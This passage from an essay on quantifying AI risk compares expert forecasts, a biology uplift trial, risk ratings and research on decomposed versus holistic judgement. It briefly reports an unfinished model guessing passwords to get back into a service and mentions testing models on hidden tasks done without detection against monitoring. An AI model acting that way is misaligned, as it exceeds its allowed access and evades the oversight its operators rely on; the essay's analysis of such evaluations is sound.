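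OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. If the experts meant their conditional forecasts literally, their estimate for 2028 should have moved most of the way from 0.3% to 1.5%. But the later survey, which the institute began planning in August 2025, again had a median of 0.3%. That survey used a different panel and covered a slightly broader outcome, so the experts weren't necessarily inconsistent. Still, the unchanged median suggests that forecasters may react less to a real test result than their conditional forecasts imply.

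The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also doesn't isolate the uplift from the tested skill, because an expert who imagines AI passing the test early may infer that AI is improving quickly in other ways and raise the forecast for that reason too. To isolate it, the organisers would have to ask experts to hold AI's other abilities constant.

### A laboratory trial with a known result

Nobody can yet check forecasts about 2028, but researchers have measured how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, which is one thing those forecasts depend on. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety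 classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters. There are some signs of a benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues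 pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Who predicted the trial best

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median forecasts of the share of people who would complete all three core tasks. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

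| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, the virologists were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 forecasters included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

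This is fairly weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions. The groups were small, and the differences between their medians were not statistically significant. The results were also lower than most people expected, which favoured anyone who tends to give low numbers. A single trial can't distinguish that habit from skill. If the models had helped far more than anyone expected, the virologists' forecasts might have been the most accurate.

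The ranking also depends on what the forecasts are for. A risk model would use the ratio, which measures how much AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, which is closer to the actual result than the superforecasters' 2.0 and nearly equal to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks in their pooled analysis. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of each person's ratio. The virologists expected far too many beginners to succeed, but they may have had a better idea of how little the models would add.

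### What the trial changed about epidemic risk

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

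The range of answers became much narrower. People may have learned from the evidence, but they may also have moved towards one another's numbers, which wouldn't make the forecasts more accurate.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 5% of people succeed with the internet alone and 25% succeed with language models. Although success is five times as common with models, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. It rose to 1.3% if half the people with models succeeded. These answers fit the earlier formula for losses when AI helps only some attackers, which multiplies the baseline by $1 + s(u - 1)$. Here $s$ is the share of the risk that comes from people like the trial's participants, and $u$ is the factor by which AI multiplies their success, assuming it changes nothing else.

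With $u = 5$, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that $s$ is about 0.33. With $u = 10$, a rise to 1.3% implies about 0.37. The median answers are therefore consistent with beginners accounting for roughly a third of the risk. Nobody asked the forecasters for that share, and they may have reasoned differently. For example, if they assumed that better AI would also lead more people to try, the implied share would be smaller.

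### From a trial to a rare catastrophe

Forecasters who predict a trial's results well may not predict epidemics well. The trial had a fixed design and produced results within months. An epidemic also depends on whether anybody wants to cause one, whether the police notice, and how the disease spreads, and the trial measured none of these.

The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%. They still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

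What happens in 2028 won't settle the disagreement either, because a year without such an outbreak is almost equally likely whether the true risk is 0.1% or 1%. Forecasters can build a track record on common events, but for rare ones they would need many comparable questions, and the events may be too different to compare.

Experts have also erred in opposite directions on related questions. The 2025 panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, while the later panel expected models to help beginners in a laboratory more than they did. Raising every estimate of AI's effect to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

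### MIT's ratings of 24 risks

Panels can also rate many risks on the same scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 with 272 experts. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. According to MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the experts judged how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity, once assuming business as usual and once assuming practical safeguards were in place.

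The researchers call an outcome catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm to civilisation on a comparable scale. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level within five years. With safeguards, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

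The results are easy to misread because the two thresholds for catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion, are so different. At the American government's figure of $13.2 million per death, a million deaths equal $13.2 trillion, or 132 times the financial threshold. Carlsmith notes that $100 billion is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. When experts give a 10% chance of catastrophe, they may therefore mean an expensive recession if they are rating unemployment and mass death if they are rating weapons.

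The ratings also can't be combined into a total, because the categories overlap. A single cyberattack by a highly capable AI system could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and perhaps under concentration of power. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if all the ratings described the same events. The ratings are more useful for deciding which risks to study first, if readers remember how many different harms each one covers.

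### From "very low" to "low"

Some developers publish their conclusions only in words. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 assessed the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions, meaning harmful things a model does against its developer's intentions. Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", an earlier, very capable model. The main reasons were that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and behaved no more worryingly, than a model Anthropic had already released. Anthropic had seen a few bad signs, such as an unfinished version of Opus 5 guessing common passwords to try to get back into a service. It considered such behaviour a minor risk because the model was only trying to finish its task.

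Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its risk report of August 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 kept the new rating and explained that the company had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The disclosed incidents are evidence about how well Anthropic and others can predict what their models will do, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change as a response to "uncertainty, not new evidence".

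As in the bank's simulation, greater uncertainty can raise the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Suppose a developer thinks the annual chance of catastrophe is almost certainly 0.01%, with a 1% chance that its arguments are wrong and the true figure is 2%. The average is about 0.03%. If the incidents raise the chance that the arguments are wrong to 10%, the average rises to about 0.21%, seven times as high, though 0.01% is still the most likely figure. Anthropic's explanation is compatible with an increase of this size, but also with a much smaller or larger one.

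The change from "very low" to "low" indicates that the assessed risk rose but not by how much, because neither system card attaches a probability or a time period to the words. A reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a thousand or one in twenty, or compare it with another developer's "low". The two ratings also cover different outcomes. The July rating is for "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions contribute to, whereas the September rating is for "catastrophic harm" from misalignment. If the second outcome is narrower, the same underlying risk should have received a lower rating, not a higher one.

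The risk can also change while a verbal rating such as "low" stays the same. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on one test of carrying out hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic had also strengthened its monitoring, and it concluded that the overall risk was still low. That may be correct, but a reader can't tell how much risk the greater ability added or how much the better monitoring removed.

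Anthropic gives detailed arguments for its ratings. Its risk report divides the case into separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and assesses particular pathways to harm. The final rating is holistic because Anthropic publishes no rule for turning these assessments into a single word.

### Knowledge that no factor captures

Anthropic's August decision also illustrates the strongest argument for holistic judgement, which is that people can respond to a warning that their model of the risk is incomplete before they know which part is missing. The company's listed arguments still supported a risk level of "very low", but it had reason to trust them less. A calculation that simply combined those arguments would have given the same answer as before.

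Experts may also know things that are hard to assign to any one input. Suppose the bank's fraud manager notices that the payments team is losing experienced staff and that customers have started reporting unusually well-informed callers. She may reasonably put the annual loss above the calculated $640,000 without knowing whether attempts, successes or the loss from each success will rise. If she had to change a single input, she might pick the wrong one or leave out what she noticed. An overall estimate can also include unlisted pathways and, as in MIT's study, harms that nobody knows how to express in dollars.

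An analyst can add some of this knowledge to a calculation, for example by widening a range or raising the estimate in the row for all other threats. But choosing the new number is itself a holistic judgement. Experts also make a holistic judgement when they decide what the laboratory trial implies about epidemics, because the trial did not test most of what matters.

An expert's holistic judgement deserves more weight if the expert has had a chance to learn from mistakes. The fraud manager sees her bank's losses every month, so she can check whether her past worries were justified. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI-assisted epidemics. An expert's feeling that the risk is higher than the model's estimate could come from real knowledge or just from a frightening story, and readers can't tell which from the final number.

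## Experiments that compare decomposed and holistic judgement

Nobody knows the true risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, so we can't check whether a total calculated from estimates of its parts or an expert's overall figure comes closer to it. Psychologists have instead compared the two methods on questions with known answers. They ask some people to estimate a whole quantity, such as the number of car accidents in a year, and ask others to estimate its parts. They then combine the parts by a fixed rule and see which method came closer to the true answer.

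Decomposition could help because people may know some of the parts almost exactly, and unrelated errors in the other parts partly cancel. It could also hurt, because errors in the same direction compound and people may know the whole better than its parts. For example, a shopkeeper who sees her total sales every month may have little idea how many customers she has or what each one spends.

Suppose that each of $n$ parts is typically wrong by a factor of $k$, and that the errors (in logarithms) have a correlation of $\rho$. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of

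$$k^{\sqrt{n[1 + (n-1)\rho]}}$$

If three parts are each wrong by a factor of 1.5, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5 raises the error in their product from a factor of 2.0 to 2.7. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives an expression for the random error in a decomposed probability, which an analyst can compare with the error in a direct estimate. Only experiments can show how large people's errors are and how strongly they are correlated.

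### Very large numbers

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected decomposition to help most with very large, unfamiliar numbers, because people have little feeling for them. As an example, they cite one of Armstrong's own papers, from 1975, which said a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards in a contest instead of 66.5 million. Later papers repeated the misprint without questioning it.

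A reanalysis of 15 problems from two earlier studies measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the correct answer or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. Nine of the problems had large answers that people were very unsure about. Decomposition cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on the six of these that came from one study, and from 18.0 to 5.7 on the other three. Of the remaining six problems, decomposition helped with one but raised the typical error ratio on the other five from 1.8 to 2.3.

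The fall from 99.3 to 3.0 probably exaggerates the benefit of decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong chose those six problems partly because people's direct estimates disagreed widely. When estimates disagree that much, most must be far from the truth, so the selection favoured problems on which direct judgement had done badly.

Their new experiment is less open to this objection. They recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities directly or from parts. The participants made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The table shows the average (geometric mean) error ratios. The last column divides the direct error by the error from parts, so a figure above 1 means decomposition helped.

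| Problem | Correct answer | Direct | From parts | Direct ÷ parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| American presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 20 |
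| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

Decomposition helped with five of the six large numbers, though only the gains for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant. Dividing one error ratio by the other, as in the last column, gives a typical improvement of three- to fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as "approximately a 20-fold improvement" because they subtract the ratios instead. For the four small numbers, division shows that decomposition made the typical error about 1.4 times as large. They report a 458% increase, which is also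 a difference between ratios.

The worst result, on the question about Argentine immigrants, came from replacing a fairly small number with parts that were no easier to estimate. People disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole. One part was the population of the United States, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of two, though a professional analyst would have looked it up.

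Decomposition also seems to have prevented enormous mistakes without producing many precise answers. Across all ten problems, 9.0% of the decomposed estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct estimates. Both groups were badly overconfident. Participants who decomposed expected 32.6% of their answers to be that close, and those who estimated directly expected 38.9%.

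### Ranges as well as best guesses

A risk model also needs a range for each input. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for probability distributions of quantities from an almanac. Some gave the distribution directly, some gave distributions for parts that the experimenters had chosen, and some chose the parts themselves. Decomposition made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's middle estimates or to their calibration, meaning how often the truth fell within the ranges they gave. Who chose the parts made no difference either.

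Decomposition changed the direction of the errors. People who judged the whole directly tended to underestimate it, and the true value was often higher than a number they had been 99% sure it would not exceed. People who worked from parts tended to overestimate it, and the true value was often lower than a number they had been 99% sure it would exceed. In the multiple-stage fallacy, by contrast, decomposed estimates come out too low. That fallacy concerns chains of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, whereas an estimate of a quantity can be too high by any factor.

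MacGregor and Armstrong mention that the participants in this experiment found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, but this feeling was evidently a poor guide to accuracy. However, they also cite an experiment by Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) in which decomposition gave more accurate estimates for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. The evidence is mixed even for large numbers.

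Experts who decompose a problem can be overconfident too. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) quote an official review of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, whose reviewers were certain that the study's error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much. They blamed poor data and statistics, and inconsistencies in how the study carried uncertainty through its calculations. This doesn't show that a direct estimate would have been better. Slovic and colleagues also describe seven well-known engineers who directly estimated how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it.

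### Forecasting a sum when its parts are related

Analysts add estimates across pathways as well as multiplying factors, and the pathways may be related. In *The Sum and Its Parts*, Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas tested how well people handle such relations. Students saw 80 periods of sales history for two products and then forecast the next 30 periods one at a time. Some forecast each product separately, and the researchers added the two forecasts. Others saw and forecast only the combined sales.

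Each product's sales changed because of lasting shifts in demand and temporary blips. The researchers varied whether the shifts and blips moved the two products' sales in the same or opposite directions. The table shows the average error in the forecast of total sales, next to the error of the best possible forecasting rule.

| Shifts | Blips | Best rule | Forecast each product, then add | Forecast the total |
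|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 71 | 84 | 89 |
| Same direction | Same direction | 98 | 120 | 124 |
| Opposite | Opposite | 18 | 45 | 19 |
| Same direction | Opposite | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Opposite | Same direction | 71 | 92 | 86 |

Adding separate forecasts did slightly better in the first two rows, although the difference in the second could be due to chance. In the third row, the two products are near substitutes, so customers who leave one buy the other. Total sales therefore change little and are easy to forecast directly. People who forecast each product had to predict two volatile series, and their errors added up.

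In the last two rows, each product's sales contain information about the other's. If shifts move both products together and blips move them apart, a rise in both is probably a lasting shift, and the best rule adjusts the next forecast of the total by 98% of the last error. If shifts move them apart and blips move them together, a rise in both is probably temporary, and the best rule adjusts by only 15%. People who forecast the products separately adjusted by about 70% in both cases, because they ignored what had happened to the other product. Those who forecast the total adjusted by 82% and 42%, which was closer to the best rule in both cases but still wrong.

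Kremer and colleagues call this "tunnel vision". They repeated the last two cases with 23 professional forecasters from a large American company, who also did better when they forecast the total. Showing students the total that their separate forecasts implied did not solve the problem. For the near substitutes, it lowered the average error only from 45 to 39.

When criminals switch between pathways, as customers switch between products, the total number of attempts may be steadier than the number on either pathway. An analyst who forecasts each pathway separately could then do worse than one who forecasts the total and divides it between the pathways. But the students who forecast sales learned the actual figure after every forecast, while an analyst of rare AI risks gets hardly any such feedback.

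People can also overlook relations between safeguards. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. If each system had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

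The results also depend on which parts the analyst lists. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full diagram had six named branches, including battery, fuel and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw a version without three of the named branches. They should have counted the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems", but according to a later account by Slovic and colleagues, they counted only some of them.

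| Group | "All other problems", full tree | Correct figure for the shorter tree | Actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first shorter tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, second shorter tree | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics, first shorter tree | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The "correct" figure assumes that the people who saw the full tree were right. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This seems a little harsh, since on the same shorter tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to the last category and the students only 16%. There were just 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

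In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the participants' error, including the obvious one, that they trusted the diagram to include everything important. They found that the main cause was availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. Uncertainty about which causes belonged in which category made the bias worse.

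This matters for the "everything else" row in a risk model. The car experiment fixed the total at 100 failures, so people gave the missing share to the branches they could see. An analyst who estimates each row in dollars has no fixed total, so any risk missing from both the named rows and the last row is left out of the total. If the bank's analysts forgot a pathway worth $400,000 a year and raised the last row by only 41% of that, their total would be $236,000 too low. A second experiment supports this, since people who saw a shorter tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

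An overall judgement has the same problem, because an expert without a list must also rely on whatever comes to mind. But a printed list can make the problem worse by drawing attention away from what it leaves out.

### Spelling out the possibilities

A longer list can push an estimate up. In the 1978 study, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person can think of for it. The judged probability that $A$ is true rather than $B$ is

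$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where $s$ is the support. Describing $A$ as a list of specific possibilities reminds people of evidence they would have missed, so $s(A)$ rises although the event is the same. Suppose a board member's support for "the assistant causes a serious loss this year" is 2, and for "it doesn't" is 8. She puts the probability at 20%. If the question lists leaked records, wrong advice and fraudulent payments, her support for a loss might rise to 3 and her estimate to 27%. If the question instead lists the safeguards that could prevent a loss, her support for the other side might rise to 12 and her estimate would fall to 14%.

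Tversky and Koehler confirmed both effects in experiments. They also found that the first effect was smaller when they asked people for frequencies, such as "how many banks out of 1,000?" In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory by giving physicians short case descriptions, and found that physicians also discount unstated possibilities.

Longer descriptions don't always raise estimates. In an experiment by Wisniewski and colleagues, naming untypical examples lowered the judged probability, perhaps because people then thought mainly about those examples. Asking about "payment fraud, by means of a forged court order or in any other way" might therefore produce a lower estimate than asking about "payment fraud". Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, also found that longer descriptions could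 raise or lower estimates.

Decomposition can therefore bias an estimate either way. Listing many alternative routes to a harm tends to raise the estimate, especially if experts are reluctant to give very small probabilities. If the correct annual probability for each of Huwyler's 53 sub-threats is 0.1%, an expert who gives each one 1% will expect about one event every two years instead of one every 19. Listing many necessary steps tends to lower the estimate, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. Most risk models contain both kinds of list, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

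### Evidence on forecasting questions

Few of these experiments tested the method used by AI forecasters such as Carlsmith, who multiply conditional probabilities to answer a yes-or-no question about the future. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is hardly any evidence for this use. It relies on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with a control group's holistic ones. In one, people forecast a series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. In another, people did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one by one. Lawrence and colleagues thought that many other proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith", or on the argument that it leaves a record of the reasoning.

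The post points out that splitting a sales series into trend and season is very different from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of events. This is a fair objection to using the old studies to support decomposition, but it doesn't show that decomposition makes forecasts worse. The arguments that it does are mainly conceptual, such as Yudkowsky's.

One commenter on the post objected that predictions in sport already show that decomposition works. To estimate a football team's chance of winning the World Cup, a forecaster combines its chances in each match. The method should work in this case because every match resembles thousands of earlier ones and bookmakers soon find out whether their probabilities are accurate, whereas forecasters have no such record for the steps of an AI catastrophe.

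Other replies raised possible problems with any test. People who decompose a question may do better only because they think about it for longer. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment has this weakness, since time constraints meant that participants who worked from parts received half as many problems. On the other hand, an imposed set of parts may interrupt a forecaster's natural approach to the question. One commenter noted that breaking questions down is part of the standard advice to superforecasters, but apparently found no randomised trial of that advice.

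The post suggests a small experiment in which four forecasters divide 70 questions between them and spend 20 minutes on each, decomposing some and not others. That would take each forecaster about six hours, but it could detect only a very large effect. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference in average score between two sets of 35 questions would have a margin of error of about 0.12. One method would therefore have to beat the other by about 0.12 for the experiment to detect a difference, which is about half the score of someone who always answers 50% (0.25).

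### How far the results apply to AI risk

Direct estimates of AI risk vary enormously, as the surveys on epidemics showed, so AI risk resembles the problems on which decomposition helped most. But MacGregor and Armstrong recommend decomposing a problem only if people also disagree less about the parts, and about the result of combining them, than about the whole. Righetti's model of bioterrorism meets this condition for the number of science graduates, but probably not for how often they would attempt an attack.

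The rate of attempts is also a very small number, which people may judge badly. MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers to cause the opposite error from very large ones, but none of their ten problems involved a very small number. Slovic and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked members of the public how many Americans die each year from various causes. The average estimate for botulism was 183, when the true figure was 2, and the average for heart disease was about 24,000, when the true figure was 738,000. Specialists may do better, but these results are a reason to suspect that estimates of rare attacks are too high, whether experts give them directly or as inputs to a model.

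The experiments were easier than risk analysis in two other ways. The researchers could choose parts that were certain to combine into the right answer, while nobody knows whether a list of AI pathways is complete or has the right steps. The correct answers, such as the area of the United States, also didn't depend on anyone's estimate, whereas attackers may change their plans when a bank acts on its risk model. I think the experiments are better evidence about the mistakes analysts are likely to make than about whether decomposed or holistic judgement is more accurate for AI.

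A more relevant test would be fairly easy to run. Forecasts of the laboratory trial were compared between groups of people, not between methods. Before the next such trial, the organisers could randomly assign half the forecasters to estimate the share of beginners who will complete every task, and the other half to estimate the chance of success at each task given success at the earlier ones. Both groups would get the same amount of time, and the results would arrive within months. This would test the two methods on the probability of completing a pathway, but not on how often anyone would start one.

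## What an explicit decomposition lets others check and decide

Even if decomposition is no more accurate than direct judgement, it gives other people more they can check. Suppose two of the bank's advisers estimate the expected annual loss from disclosed records, one at $400,000 and the other at $1.6 million. With only these totals, the board can average them or choose the adviser it trusts more. If the advisers break their estimates down, the board may find that both expect 40 attempts a year at $500,000 per disclosure, but that one gives each attempt a 2% chance of success and the other 8%. The bank can then stage 500 attempts of its own. About 10 should succeed if the first adviser is right, and about 40 if the second is.

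The breakdown also helps the board decide whether the test is worth running. A filter that stops three-quarters of successful disclosures would save $300,000 a year by the first adviser's figures and $1.2 million by the second's. If the filter costs $250,000 a year, the bank should buy it whichever adviser is right. If it costs $600,000, the bank should buy it only if the second adviser is right.

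Both advisers may be wrong that a disclosure costs $500,000. If it costs $1 million, both totals double, but the advisers still disagree about the same factor and the same test would still settle it. The error would affect whether to buy the $600,000 filter, which would then pay for itself even on the first adviser's figures.

### Whether to ask experts for the total

SaferAI asks its experts about one factor at a time. In an online discussion of the nine cyber risk models, one critic guessed that experts would do better if SaferAI fully described a new AI model to them and asked them to estimate the annual damage directly. The critic argued that benchmark scores convey little about what a model like Claude Mythos Preview would do in the world.

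The critic worried mainly that the multiplication leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to profits and losses. Governments may also intervene if losses mount, and AI may help defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would, and an expert who estimates the total directly can account for all of them.

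SaferAI's researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. The experts often interpreted even narrow questions differently, so if asked for a total, they might each imagine a different scenario. The researchers also cited a standard textbook on elicitation, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which more detailed questions led to better estimates. But they accepted that the studies might not apply to their models, and that errors in combining the answers could cancel the benefit.

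They also said experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every input but not on the total, they must disagree about how the inputs combine, and the organisers' choice of formula hides that disagreement. The critic's argument seems right, provided the experts have the same scenario in mind. Organisers could check by giving everyone the same written scenario and asking for both the inputs and the total. An expert whose total is five times the product of her own inputs could then explain what the formula omits.

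SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find unrealistic parts of its models, but it hasn't had the time to do this or the money to pay experts for it. The two sides partly agree, since the critic also supported asking experts to explain their totals, with rough calculations where useful, to make the totals easier to audit. SaferAI wants to know where the risk comes from as well as how large it is, and a total alone doesn't show the sources.

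### Objections to the numbers

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare very different risks or to allocate resources. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but share this concern, because people tend to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. One remedy is to give each estimate a range and a level of confidence, but this works only if the range reaches the people making the decision. A board that hears "$1.13 million" may well forget the 7% chance that the average loss exceeds $2 million. Verbal ratings such as "low" avoid false precision, but readers can't tell how large a risk they describe.

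An analyst can also adjust the inputs to get a desired answer. The bank's simulated average of $1.13 million is above the board's limit of $1 million. Lowering all nine inputs by 5% would reduce the average to about $970,000, and the ranges are so wide that nobody could call a 5% change unreasonable. A manager who estimates the total directly can lower it just as easily and leaves less evidence. When the inputs are on record, a reviewer can at least notice that all nine moved in the same direction.

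That safeguard depends on an independent reviewer. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers have often chosen and paid their outside assessors, decided what they could examine, and sometimes been able to block publication of bad results. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues argued that an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit it. They also favoured sharing a risk model's broad findings widely. Because the details could help attackers, they would give the detailed scenarios, values and parts of the model's structure only to trusted technical bodies. Most readers then couldn't repeat the calculation and would have to trust the people who could.

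The objection about neglected factors is harder to answer. A detailed model can seem complete, and publishing its inputs doesn't reveal a pathway that nobody listed. Comparing its total with experts' direct estimates may expose a gap, but not if the experts overlooked the same pathway.

Finally, risk models are expensive to maintain. SaferAI's human panel took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, so repeating it for all nine scenarios would cost about $90,000 each time. AI developers could easily afford this, but suitable experts are scarce, and a new AI model may come out before a panel finishes. Simulated experts are faster and cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues point out that this means using AI to assess the risks of AI, and more capable systems might bias their answers.

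The workshop's participants suggested recording each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence. The people who maintain the risk model could then revise it when something important changes, such as when a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack appears, instead of waiting for a fixed date. For example, if the bank connects its assistant to a new payment system, the analysts would need to revisit the fraud estimates but could probably keep the estimates for wrong advice.

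### The Reactor Safety Study

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against decades of past events, as insurers can with a model of flood losses. The model is also meant to help prevent the events that would test it. Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. It based this estimate on two American plants and extended the result to 100. In 1978 an official review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found the study's error bands too narrow and couldn't determine whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but still recommended the method. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

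Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had focused on. Touzet and colleagues say the accident validated the probabilistic approach, because traditional analysis had struggled to predict such combinations of failures.

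The accident is much weaker evidence about the study's estimate. American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is about 22%, so a single melt is only mildly surprising.

The world's record looks worse for the study. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and the study's estimate implied 0.7 core melts. Three major accidents had occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. But Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different from the reactors in the study. Excluding it leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two was about one in six. At Fukushima, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Counting these as independent accidents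 would exaggerate the evidence against the estimate and hide a weakness of studying reactors one at a time, which is that a single event can disable several.

After half a century, the record suggests the estimate was too low but can't establish by how much. The study's list of important causes proved useful within four years.

### The Space Shuttle

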